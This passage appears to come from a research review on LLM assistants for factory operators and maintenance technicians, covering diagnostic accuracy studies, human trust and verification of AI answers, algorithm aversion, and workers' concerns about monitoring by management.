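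Numbers in a database can be harder to retrieve than facts in a text. In *From Base Model to Maintenance Agent*, a master's thesis done with the steelmaker SSAB, Bengtsson and Nilsson (2026) compared several GPT-4.1 assistants for maintenance technicians. The best one combined cleaned-up documents, limited internet search and user-uploaded files. Assistants that also drew on a simulated maintenance database did poorly, and they concluded that the LLM's data retrieval was not good enough for reliable work with numbers.

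Matching a symptom to a fault requires some interpretation. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), tested how well an LLM does this, using a 1998 US Army truck manual that lists 224 malfunctions in 22 vehicle systems. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 short descriptions of the kind a driver might give, such as "a lot of water comes out when draining air tanks". For each description, GPT-3.5 picked several possible faults from the manual's list, and the answer counted as a hit if the correct fault was among them. For comparison, they also ran a search that returned the closest entries without using an LLM.

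| Method | Correct fault among the suggestions | Correct vehicle system among the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Search without an LLM | 86.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with the fault list only | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with raw manual passages | 64.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with cleaned passages | 62.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with the manual reorganised by fault | 57.3% | 90.7% |

Search clearly performed best and was more than twice as fast. Supplying passages from the manual (RAG) made GPT-3.5 worse at naming the exact fault. In about 17 percent of cases, the search and GPT-3.5 alone both succeeded while at least two of the three RAG versions failed, probably because the extra text interfered with the model's answers. GPT-3.5 did better than the search when the problem was described in different words from the manual's. It matched "temperature gauge rises into the red zone during operation" to the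 fault "Engine Overheats", whereas the search returned other entries about temperature.

These results are weak evidence about current assistants. Lukens and colleagues deliberately tested GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4.1, which wrote the descriptions, and a newer model might close the gap. GPT-4.1 also worked from the manual's text, so its descriptions probably resemble the manual more than a driver's would, which favours search. On the other hand, GPT-3.5 was probably trained on this public manual, an advantage it would not have with a factory's private documents. Still, the test is a good reason to compare any LLM assistant with plain search before buying it.

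In an earlier version of the task, GPT-3.5 answered freely, without seeing the fault list. Lukens and colleagues report that 77 to 94 percent of its suggestions matched nothing on the list, and they call this the hallucination rate. But many of these suggestions were possible causes, such as a worn drain valve, while the manual lists symptoms a driver would notice. A mechanic might find some of them useful, so the rate does not measure the share of false answers.

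The accuracy of a diagnosis from sensor readings depends heavily on what the model receives. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on data from rotating machinery, turbofan engines, a hydraulic test rig and an automated production system. Without the sensor data, GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses agreed with the expert-validated answer in 62 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 59 percent. With a summary of the readings before the event, the figures rose to 71 and 73 percent. Adding a map of known failure types and their symptoms made little difference, but requiring the models to cite their evidence raised agreement to 89 and 87 percent. The full system, which also includes a risk simulator, reached 94 and 95 percent. The two models were within three points of each other at every stage, so the system around the model mattered much more than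 the choice between them.

The models were much worse at predicting whether a maintenance action would raise or lower the risk of failure. They were right only about 45 percent of the time, which Shyalika and colleagues describe as near chance, and neither sensor data nor the requirement to cite evidence helped. Access to the simulator raised the figures to 88 and 91 percent. But the reference answers also came from a statistical risk model, which experts reviewed, so the improvement mostly shows that an LLM can pass on a simulator's result. Nobody carried out the maintenance to see if the machine became safer. A more practical gain is that severe overclaims, in which an answer goes well beyond its evidence, fell from 28 to 2 percent in the experts' ratings.

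*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can choose the right maintenance action when a monitoring rule signals a problem. On a set of 40 questions, 29 models scored between 25 and 80 percent, with an average of 56 percent. The tasks and models in these studies differ too much to compare the scores directly, but good answers about grease temperatures do not show that an assistant can also choose a repair.

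### Do people work better with an assistant?

An assistant with imperfect answers can still improve work if the alternative is worse. *Assessment of a large language model based digital intelligent assistant* (Colabianchi, Costantino and Sabetta, 2024) compared a voice assistant with an instruction manual in an experiment at Sapienza University of Rome. The participants were 30 master's students in management engineering with no experience of the task, because the researchers had difficulty recruiting manufacturing workers.

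The task was a simplified version of work at a company that assembles cases for electromedical instruments. Participants had to choose the right box, fit two dividers, put in the required numbers of screws, nails and other parts, and attach a label. All of them first practised with the manual. Then 15 students assembled two boxes using the assistant, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo and drew its answers from the same manual, while the other 15 kept using the manual. Nobody had a time limit.

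| | With the assistant | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 11 | 19 |
| Defects that wrong answers caused | 6 | – |
| Average time for two boxes | 524 seconds | 386 seconds |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 32 | 42 |
| Time pressure (0–100) | 23 | 47 |
| Effort (0–100) | 27 | 38 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 18 | 36 |

The students asked the assistant 286 questions, and the researchers judged 93 percent of the answers accurate, 5 percent inaccurate and 3 percent hallucinations (the figures are rounded). One student asked how many nails to put in and where. The assistant said four, one in each corner of the compartments, but according to the manual, all four go in a single compartment.

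Wrong answers from the assistant caused six of the 11 defects in the assistant group, so these students made only five mistakes of their own, compared with 19 in the other group. The assistant seems to have prevented many mistakes while introducing a new source of error. Each group made three defects when inserting the parts, and the assistant caused all three in its group. It gave about 20 wrong answers in total, so most of them evidently caused no defects.

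Colabianchi and colleagues call the improvement in quality significant, but they report no statistical test. If each of the 30 defects had been equally likely to occur in either group, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 19 would happen about one time in five. The uncertainty is greater than this because one confused student could cause several defects. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the assistant improved quality.

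The evidence that the assistant slowed people down is stronger. The individual times in the paper's appendix give a difference of 138 seconds, or 36 percent, with a standard error of 38 seconds, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Colabianchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the time the prototype took to listen and prepare its replies. Without those delays, the times would have been almost identical. A current system might respond faster, but when a production line is stopped, any wait for a reply prolongs the stoppage.

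The students with the assistant took longer but felt less time pressure. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, while physical demand and satisfaction with their own performance hardly differed between the groups. Colabianchi and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant's novelty may explain some of this. The other students also had to keep consulting a manual they found tedious, which made it easier for the assistant to compare well. An experienced operator who knows the procedure by heart would have less to gain from either aid.

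The small user studies at Oak Ridge collected opinions but did not measure work. In the first, five researchers compared answers to six prompts about composite materials from plain GPT-4o and an assistant with a library of specialist articles, without knowing which system wrote which answer. They preferred each system on three prompts. One participant noticed that neither answer to a question mentioned the method commonly used in industry. In the second study, three staff members rated the equipment assistant's answers between 4 and 4.66 out of 5, depending on the prompt. One wanted to know how to choose a suitable clamp force, and another objected to an irrelevant detail. These ratings are encouraging, but someone who reads an answer without trying it on the machine may miss an error.

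A trial with working technicians is more informative. Löwhagen, Schwendener and Netland (2025) developed a RAG chatbot for highly skilled technicians who diagnose faults while preparing newly built trains for service. According to SkillsYouNeed's *Using AI for Problem-Solving and Troubleshooting*, technicians with the chatbot scored significantly higher than those without it, both overall and on individual tasks, but completed about the same number of tasks. Lukens and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that assistants benefit less experienced technicians. Like the Sapienza experiment, the trial suggests that assistants improve the quality of work without speeding it up.

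Other studies test assistants in everyday work. *Adaptive Fehlersuche in der Instandhaltung* (Dixit and Schwab, 2026) describes a troubleshooting assistant validated over a two-month test phase at an industrial plant. The assistant leads users through fault trees, which branch from a symptom to possible causes, and changes to the trees need approval. *AI Advice Depth and Breadth in Technical Customer Support*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is a field experiment with technicians, planned for June to August 2025, that measures how long problems take to resolve and how good the advice is. It compares a concise chatbot with a verbose one, so it can show which style works better but not whether technicians do better with a chatbot than without one.

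### Why a good test score may not carry over to a plant

Tests of these assistants often use questions drawn from the documents that contain the answers. The Oak Ridge researchers used another AI tool, NotebookLM, to generate the equipment questions from the machine manuals, so every question had an answer there. They acknowledge that their assistant may answer too generally when the manual does not cover a question. Questions in factories often fall outside the manual. In *Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting*, Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis describe technical knowledge as spread across experienced staff, design documents, troubleshooting guides and old correspondence, so an assistant may lack much of it.

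The effect on accuracy is easy to estimate. If *s* is the share of questions that the documents answer, *a* the accuracy on those questions and *b* the accuracy on the rest, then

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time on questions that a plant's documents answer and 50 percent of the time on other questions. It would score 95 percent on a benchmark with only documented questions. If the documents answer 60 percent of what operators ask, it would be right 77 percent of the time in the plant (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, and a real plant would have to log its operators' questions to find its own.

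Most of these tests also fail to detect outdated documents and undocumented modifications because, as in the Delft benchmark, the document defines the correct answer. An assistant that quotes an old pressure setting gets full marks even if a mechanic has since fitted a valve that needs a different setting.

The diagnosis figures in *IndustryAssetEQA* also depend on good sensor data. For each event, the software gave the models the average, spread, minimum, maximum and trend of every signal, along with the maintenance history. Many machines lack a sensor on the part that fails, or store the readings where the assistant can't access them. On such questions, an assistant that knows only the manuals may score closer to the roughly 60 percent that the models achieved without sensor data. Connecting the assistant to current readings could help. *IM-Chat*, for example, can suggest machine settings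 from the current temperature and humidity, but someone has to build and maintain that connection for each process.

Operators also ask less clear questions than test designers do. The truck descriptions that GPT-4.1 wrote name the part and the symptom, while a hurried operator may mention neither. Speech recognition adds another source of error. In the Sapienza experiment, it got at least one word wrong in 62 of the 286 questions, but GPT-4 Turbo answered only three of those inaccurately. The students spoke in a quiet room, though, so this result may not hold on a loud filling line.

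The marking can also be misleading. At Oak Ridge, automatic measures that compare an answer's wording with a reference answer gave poor scores to two pairs of answers that an expert considered completely correct. When Lukens and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to mark the fault suggestions, the resulting hit rates were 11 to 27 percentage points too high, depending on the method. Buyers should therefore ask who or what did the marking behind an advertised accuracy figure.

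Demonstrations are weaker evidence than any of these tests. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable LLM-Supported Troubleshooting*, for instance, presents a prototype that uses prepared responses to fixed scenarios. Such a prototype can show what an assistant might look like, but not how often it would be right. Lukens and colleagues advise companies to measure performance systematically from the start of a project instead of relying on polished sample conversations, and then to run a pilot under realistic conditions.

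### How often are human experts wrong?

An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time would be a good adviser if colleagues were right 60 percent of the time, but not if they were right 95 percent of the time. Most of the studies above cannot measure how often experts are wrong, because they use experts to decide which answers are correct. The Sapienza experiment measured human errors directly, but its participants were students with a manual.

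*DiagnosticIQ* is one of the few studies to put the same questions to people and models. Nine people answered the 40 questions about maintenance actions and averaged 45 percent, with individual scores from 25 to 67.5 percent. The 29 models averaged 56 percent. Seven models scored higher than the best person, and none scored lower than the worst person. This result is a reason to doubt that a person with relevant knowledge will usually be right.

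The study does not show that assistants are better than experts. With only 40 questions, six models were significantly better than the average person, and none was significantly better than the best person. The researchers call the panel small and do not claim that leading models match certified fault-detection specialists. The written questions also gave people no more information than they gave the models, whereas a colleague on the shop floor knows the line and can inspect the machine. But that colleague may also be tired, busy or guessing, which a quiet written test does not capture either.

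In a fair comparison, the assistant and the colleagues whom operators would normally ask would answer operators' real questions, and specialists would mark the answers without knowing who gave them. Researchers would need more than 400 answers from each source to distinguish reliably between one that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 95 percent of the time. Such studies are rare partly because expert marking is expensive, and Lukens and colleagues found it prohibitively expensive in an earlier project. For now, operators who would rather ask a nearby colleague may be choosing the more accurate source, or they may never have had reason to count that colleague's mistakes.

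## What makes industrial workers accept or reject an AI answer?

Operators rarely know how often an assistant is right, so they have to judge each answer themselves. Their judgment might depend on whether the answer comes with an explanation or a visible source, how serious a mistake would be, whether the assistant has made mistakes before, and their own experience and attitudes. Researchers have studied all of these factors, but mostly with students, office workers and online volunteers. The best experiment with factory workers tested an AI that inspects images, not an LLM.

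### Explanations: the inspectors at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran that experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Workers looked at pictures of circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. An AI image classifier gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly assigned the workers to two groups. One group saw only the score, and the other also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI had detected a possible defect.

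All 56 people available on one shift took part, including some quality engineers and team leaders. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for 13.8 years on average and knew the products well. Each had 35 minutes to check 200 images, 28 of which showed a defective board, and could compare every image with a picture of a faultless board.

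| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

Balanced accuracy gives faultless and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

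A worker who approved every board would judge about 86 percent of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent. The heatmap raised average balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 3 and 12 points. The AI alone reached 95.6 percent. People who saw only its score did worse than they would have by always following the AI, while 73 percent of those with the heatmap did better than the AI.

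Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards: it missed two defects and raised three false alarms. On average, a worker with the score alone accepted less than one of these five errors but rejected about 13 of the 195 correct predictions. A worker with the heatmap rejected about three correct predictions, so almost all of the improvement came from reducing under-reliance. Workers with the heatmap also overruled more wrong predictions. This difference was statistically significant, but it amounted to roughly one extra error caught for every two workers.

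An inspector who sees only a low score doesn't know where to look, and may search the board, find nothing and approve it. That would explain why people with only the score missed about five of the 28 defective boards, although the AI had flagged all but two. The heatmap directs inspectors to one spot, where they can usually see whether a component is missing. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no factory experience, and the heatmap helped them almost as much (6.3 points). That suggests it worked largely by showing people where to look, and less by letting experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge.

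The results were less clear when 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. With it, they followed more of the right predictions (82.1 percent, against 72.4 without it) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8 percent against 57.7). The AI was again wrong about only five images, so the drop in overruling is about a third of an image per person and may be chance. But a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge than an empty place on a circuit board, and the result suggests that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, especially when looking at the marked spot doesn't settle the question.

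An LLM assistant usually explains its answer with more text from the same model, so a wrong diagnosis can come with a plausible reason. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations tended to make people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether or not the answers were correct, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A chat assistant's closest equivalent to a heatmap is probably an instruction to look at something specific, such as the lens of a particular sensor. An operator could check the lens in seconds, but the Siemens result doesn't show that they would.

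### Sources that people can inspect

In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested how people weigh a quick answer against data they can see for themselves. They compared a chatbot built on GPT-4o with a dashboard of charts and tables, both using the same invented factory production data. The 20 participants came from two universities, in Italy and the United Kingdom, and 18 had a background in computer science. The researchers used them as stand-ins for people starting out in industrial decision-making.

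Each person did two tasks with the chatbot and two with the dashboard, so ten people used each tool on each task. In tasks 1 and 2, participants had to find a fact. In task 3, they picked the cutting machine that would save the most money by switching itself off when idle, and in task 4 they chose a sequence of machines for an urgent order. These are closer to a production manager's questions than to those of an operator with a jammed filling machine.

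| | Mental workload | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (fact) | Lower with the chatbot | 41% shorter with the chatbot | No clear difference |
| Task 2 (fact) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Task 3 (idle machines) | No clear difference | 46% shorter with the chatbot | Higher with the chatbot |
| Task 4 (urgent order) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

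All four clear differences favour the chatbot, but none remains statistically significant after a standard correction for twelve comparisons. With ten people per tool, the study could also have missed real differences on the other tasks.

Twelve participants rated the chatbot as more useful, and two the dashboard. If speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. But if they needed to be confident in the result, 18 would choose the dashboard, none would choose the chatbot, and two would use both. One participant said that seeing the raw data made them more confident in the tool's results.

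The interviews also show that some participants checked the chatbot by repeating a question to see if the answer changed. Others challenged an answer and lost confidence when the chatbot changed it. One wanted to know whether the chatbot used RAG before believing it. Participants often used the chatbot's answer to complete the task while still doubting it. Repeating a question is a weak check, because a consistent answer can still be wrong. Opening the data is a better check, but it uses some of the time the chatbot saved.

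Operators might be less wary than computer science students, who may know more than most people about how LLMs fail. The tasks were also short and nothing depended on them. One of the researchers holds a senior position at Zerynth, which supplied the dashboard, but the team also built the chatbot, so it had a stake in both tools.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether showing people more of the evidence behind an answer helps them use an assistant well, in a study of 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Their interface, PaperTrail, splits an LLM's answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the source documents. It marks claims that the sources don't support and points out what the answer omitted. They compared it with an ordinary interface that already linked sentences in the answer to passages in the documents, much as the assistant in the detergent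 factory displayed the passages it had retrieved.

Participants edited two LLM-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with each interface, and could question an LLM about the four underlying papers. Trust in the LLM was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 on a seven-point scale against 4.22. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

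A score of 1 means that someone changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain. With PaperTrail, people were more sceptical of the LLM but changed its text no more than with the ordinary interface.

Time pressure is a likely reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system responded slowly, and more than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and one complained that it looked cluttered on a laptop screen. An operator using a phone while the production line is stopped would have even less patience for a panel of matched claims.

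However, the reliance score cannot show whether people over-relied on the LLM, because it treats keeping a correct sentence the same as keeping a false one. Several participants called the LLM's output poor, and one compared it to an eighth grader's work, so at least some of them probably kept text they doubted. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the tools and some who were put off by the delays. Those 12 might have relied on the drafts even more.

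Neither study included operators, but both found that what people thought of an LLM did not match what they did with its output. If a factory adds source links and then surveys its staff, reported trust could fall even though operators follow the same answers as before. The factory might then wrongly conclude that they have become more careful.

### The cost of a mistake, and mistakes already seen

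The evidence on stakes also comes from outside factories. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, almost all in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used LLMs. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70 to 80 percent trust when the answer had to be correct. A quarter of participants said that how carefully they check depends on what an error could cause.

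Most survey participants said hallucinations had lowered their trust in LLMs only slightly (20 percent) or not at all (49 percent), while 31 percent reported a large loss. The survey may have caused part of the loss of trust by showing everyone an example of a hallucination. One participant, who apparently hadn't known about the problem, wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Operators who start using an assistant without being warned about hallucinations might react the same way when they catch the first one.

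Of the respondents, 38 percent said they always verify an LLM's answers, 51 percent said they sometimes do, and 11 percent said they never do. These figures probably overstate how much people check. Some who claimed to check everything also admitted to using summaries without checking them, and in a global survey that Ryser and colleagues cite, 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

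*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting. The study covered 153 chatbot users, of whom 70 percent were students and two thirds used a chatbot daily. Two thirds of participants agreed that they double-check answers. When asked what they always verify, 68 percent named facts, 52 percent numbers and 48 percent anything for work.

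Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, which makes a weak link easy to miss. When he excluded five people who gave the same answer to every item, the correlation became slightly negative (−0.12), though still compatible with zero. The result rules out a strong link in this group but not a modest one. If operators also show no strong link, they can trust an assistant and still compare every pressure setting with the manual out of habit. A plant could then teach operators to check the assistant's answers without teaching them to distrust it.

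Checking an answer takes more effort on a shop floor than at a desk, though. A student can look up a date in another tab, but an operator may have to fetch a manual or open a machine guard. Often the quickest check is to try the answer. That works for a small change of speed, which the operator can reverse within seconds, but it is not a safe way to find out whether a pipe is still under pressure. Operators may therefore sort answers by whether they can undo the result as well as by how serious a mistake would be. Neither survey covered whether results could be undone.

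### Attitudes, experience and age

Researchers have rarely asked hourly production workers what they think of AI. One exception is doctoral research completed at Mississippi State University in May 2026, which surveyed such workers in four regions of the United States. It measured their personality, attitudes to AI and confidence with computers, and related these to standard measures of technology acceptance. Workers' attitudes to AI and confidence in their technical skills mattered more than their personality for whether they intended to adopt a tool. Employers can use this finding, because training can build confidence but is unlikely to change personality.

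The research ended with a case study of a generative AI chatbot at a Fortune 200 manufacturer, which examined how these attitudes affected adoption and what other barriers there were. It is one of the few studies of a chatbot that a manufacturer has rolled out to its workforce. The university has embargoed the full dissertation for two years, so outsiders cannot yet check how strong the correlations were or which barriers mattered most.

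Watson and Cotten similarly found that, among 1,224 working adults in various occupations, those who considered AI useful and trusted it felt better about using it at work. Those feelings predicted whether they intended to adopt it. Neither study shows whether confidence or use came first. Confidence may lead workers to try a tool, but a good experience with it also builds confidence.

Attitudes depend on the workplace as well as the person. *Supporting technological transformation in manufacturing* (Magnani, Joblot and colleagues, 2025) describes production operators who saw opportunities in AI but sometimes found it intrusive. Kernan Freire and colleagues recorded worries about surveillance in the detergent factories. An operator who fears that managers will read their questions may avoid the assistant even if its answers are good.

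Workers who intend to adopt a tool may still reject many of its answers, so the inspectors at Siemens are better evidence of how workers treat individual answers. Despite their long experience, they followed more than 93 percent of the AI's correct predictions even without an explanation, which suggests that experienced workers do not automatically reject AI advice.

The available figures give little support to the common belief that older workers resist new technology, although they are too weak to refute it. Among the NASA staff, age had almost no correlation with trust in the LLM (−0.08 with the ordinary interface and 0.03 with PaperTrail) or with reliance on its text (0.12 and 0.00). But the group had only 26 people, too few to distinguish a correlation below about 0.39 from chance, and all but two were between 25 and 54. Ryser and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, describe the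 effect of age on trust in AI as neutral or inconsistent across studies, but they did not compare age groups in their own survey.

Age is also easy to confuse with experience, and the two had a correlation of 0.79 among the NASA staff. A 58-year-old operator who ignores the assistant may know the machine too well to need its help, but a shift lead may take this as a sign that older people dislike AI. In interviews by Kernan Freire and colleagues, the staff who took pride in not needing instructions were the experienced ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study older beginners, such as a 55-year-old who started on the line last month. If they use the assistant as readily as 25-year-old beginners, a campaign to win over older workers would be aimed at the wrong group.

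### Do people distrust machines as advisers?

Psychologists have argued for years about whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine. Those who think they do call this algorithm aversion and usually cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite and pointed out that many people had misread the earlier work.

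In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

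Suppose an operator planned to run a line at 60 canisters a minute, the assistant recommended 80, and the operator settled on 70. The operator would have moved halfway toward the recommendation, giving the advice a weight of 50 percent. In the experiment, people gave advice a weight of 45 percent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when they thought it came from people. The researchers found the same preference for algorithmic advice in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

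Logg and colleagues explain that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied a narrower case, in which participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another person's. Participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than the human forecasts. After seeing it make mistakes, people became less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because people may start out well disposed towards an algorithm and then judge its errors harshly.

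In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's. It also weakened among professionals who regularly make national security forecasts. They gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, examined when people prefer AI to humans and when they prefer humans. People slightly preferred AI (Cohen's d = 0.27, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations) when they considered it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personalization. Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI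 if either condition is unmet. MIT Sloan gives forecasting product sales as an example of a task where people tend to prefer AI.

Other reviews lean towards aversion to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer research and found a slight average preference against AI (d = −0.21), which varied with the subject and with what the researchers called the AI. They argue that the way researchers study this resistance often creates it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguishes evaluating advice from deciding whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. Operators have to decide, so studies in which people only rate advice may overstate how acceptable the assistant would be on the line.

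Several conditions on a shop floor resemble those in which algorithm appreciation faded. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the human advice came from anonymous participants and was often an average of many answers, while an operator can ask a colleague whose past repairs they remember. Operators usually also have their own idea about the fault to weigh against the assistant's. Many are experts, and after a few weeks they will have seen the assistant fail. These are reasons to expect more aversion than a weight-guessing task suggests, but no experiment has tested these conditions together with operators and an LLM.

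The kind of question probably matters as much. A grease temperature is the same for everyone and an assistant can find it quickly, so both conditions for appreciation may hold. The right filling speed for a foaming detergent on a warm afternoon depends on the state of the line, and an operator may doubt that an assistant can take this into account. The meta-analysis studied personalization, not machines that behave differently from day to day, so extending its result to filling lines is a guess, though it fits what operators said about adjusting to the product and conditions.

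Factory operators also choose between the same advisers again and again, unlike participants in most of these experiments. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 online participants and notes that most earlier evidence comes from one-off decisions. In the first study, people with experience of the task tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

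Suppose that, compared with calling a technician, following the assistant saves five minutes on 19 faults out of 20 but adds three hours of downtime on the twentieth. Over the 20 faults, the plant loses 85 minutes (180 − 95). An operator who goes by everyday experience would keep following the assistant because it usually saves time. By the time the bad answer comes, they may have stopped checking, a habit researchers call automation bias. If the bad answer came in the first week instead, the same operator might never use the assistant again.

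## How do monitoring and relations with management affect acceptance?

Operators may avoid an assistant even if its answers have always been right, because asking it can leave a record. When an operator asks a colleague how to clear error code 33 on a filling machine, both will probably soon forget the conversation. An assistant can store the question, the time and the operator's name. If the operator asks the same question three times in a month, a manager who reads the log might conclude that the machine needs repair, or that the operator is slow to learn. Reports on solved faults carry a further risk for the people who write them, because they can reveal a mistake that caused the fault as well as the know-how that fixed it.

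### A sticker over the camera

The best evidence on monitoring comes from the Delft group's two-year study in two detergent factories, although most of it concerns cameras rather than chat logs. Kernan Freire and colleagues installed cameras along a production line to help an early version of the assistant infer what an operator was working on. Software reduced each person to an anonymous skeleton of 18 points, and the assistant used the person's position to suggest replies, such as the parts of the nearest machine. Factory employees, including managers, had no access to the tracking data. The works council, which represents the employees, approved the system, and so did every operator the researchers spoke to. Posters along the line explained the system.

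Someone then put a sticker over a camera. Management pressed the researchers to fix the system and continue, but the researchers took the sticker as an implicit refusal and switched off the tracking. They note that operators may not feel safe openly opposing a new tool. A manager also told them that one operator had refused to take part because of discomfort with human tracking and covert oversight by management. It is unclear whether this operator was the person who placed the sticker.

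Most operators in the study worried that managers would watch them or judge their performance unfairly, but the majority agreed to let the system collect sensitive data such as their location if access was restricted, particularly for management. Kernan Freire and colleagues give no numbers for either group. Some operators preferred effective tracking, even if it was more intrusive, over a limited version that didn't help them. One wanted management to "invest in enough cameras to cover the entire line instead of half-measures". This operator appears only in the study's first phase, before the team installed its cameras, so the remark probably concerned a plan. The reasoning still makes sense, because someone who has accepted being filmed at one machine loses little more privacy by being filmed at the next, and gets a more useful assistant.

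Three operators and a manager who tested the final version had no privacy concerns. That version used an LLM but no cameras, so a chat assistant may worry people less than tracking does. But they tried it for half an hour at most, under an agreement that kept them anonymous. They might have felt differently if their manager could have read six months of their questions.

Software for analysing such records already exists. The Austrian trade union federation ÖGB (2026) warned about Smart Reports, an Anthropic function that lets employers analyse how staff use its AI and see which uses count as inefficient or private. According to the federation, some settings allow the results to be linked to individual employees. Even without such reports, people may hide their use of AI from colleagues and managers. In *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of LLMs in ordinary work outside industry, participants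 under-reported their use because others might see it as lazy, unethical or incompetent. An experienced operator who is proud of not needing instructions could similarly worry about a log that shows them asking for help.

Accurate records can also weaken an operator's position in a dispute. The detergent plants' productivity system measured speed badly and sometimes went offline, so when a manager asked why a shift had produced so little, operators could reply that the data were wrong. An assistant that keeps reliable records of faults and settings helps the next shift but makes that reply less convincing. Kernan Freire and colleagues therefore warn that operators may resist a system because it gives managers better information.

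### The same empty database, seen from two sides

Managers had good reasons for wanting more on record. They started the project after seeing large differences between shifts and poor adherence to standard procedures. Operators ran the same product at very different speeds, and many didn't know what speeds their colleagues achieved. One operator admitted that people often turned over the cards for routine maintenance tasks without doing them. Managers also said that some operators were often idle but didn't share what they knew, and that some hid their knowledge to keep their position of power.

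If only one person knows a fix, the plant can use it only when that person is on shift, and nobody else can check whether it is safe. The operator who poured water over a canister got the line moving again, but an engineer can't approve or forbid a fix that nobody has written down. A standard practice would also give beginners a better starting point than their trainer's habits.

The operators' case is just as reasonable. The best speed depends on many conditions, and engineers modify the machines, so a recorded best practice may soon be wrong. An operator may run a foaming detergent slowly on purpose. Some operators said that running the line left no time for reports. One said of keeping earlier systems up to date, "It takes so many man-hours, and you just don't have those." Some of the operators who most distrusted management believed that operators already shared enough, and resented the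 suggestion that they were hiding anything. One said that, after a misunderstanding about what the problem was, managers had accused them of withholding knowledge.

Operators also expected little from new tools because of past experience. A technician recalled that the plant had bought tablets for documentation seven years earlier and that staff never adopted them. Operators often told the researchers that they didn't use the existing reporting system because it was unreliable. Several said that management introduced tools without fully committing to them, while managers thought the tools worked well enough and blamed laziness.

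Interviews can't settle this disagreement, because nobody measured how long operators were idle or how much they taught each other. Both sides could cite the same poorly filled database as proof. The shortage of good reports may also perpetuate itself, since it makes the system rarely helpful and so gives operators little reason to add more. An LLM assistant that draws on such a database would also have few good reports to use.
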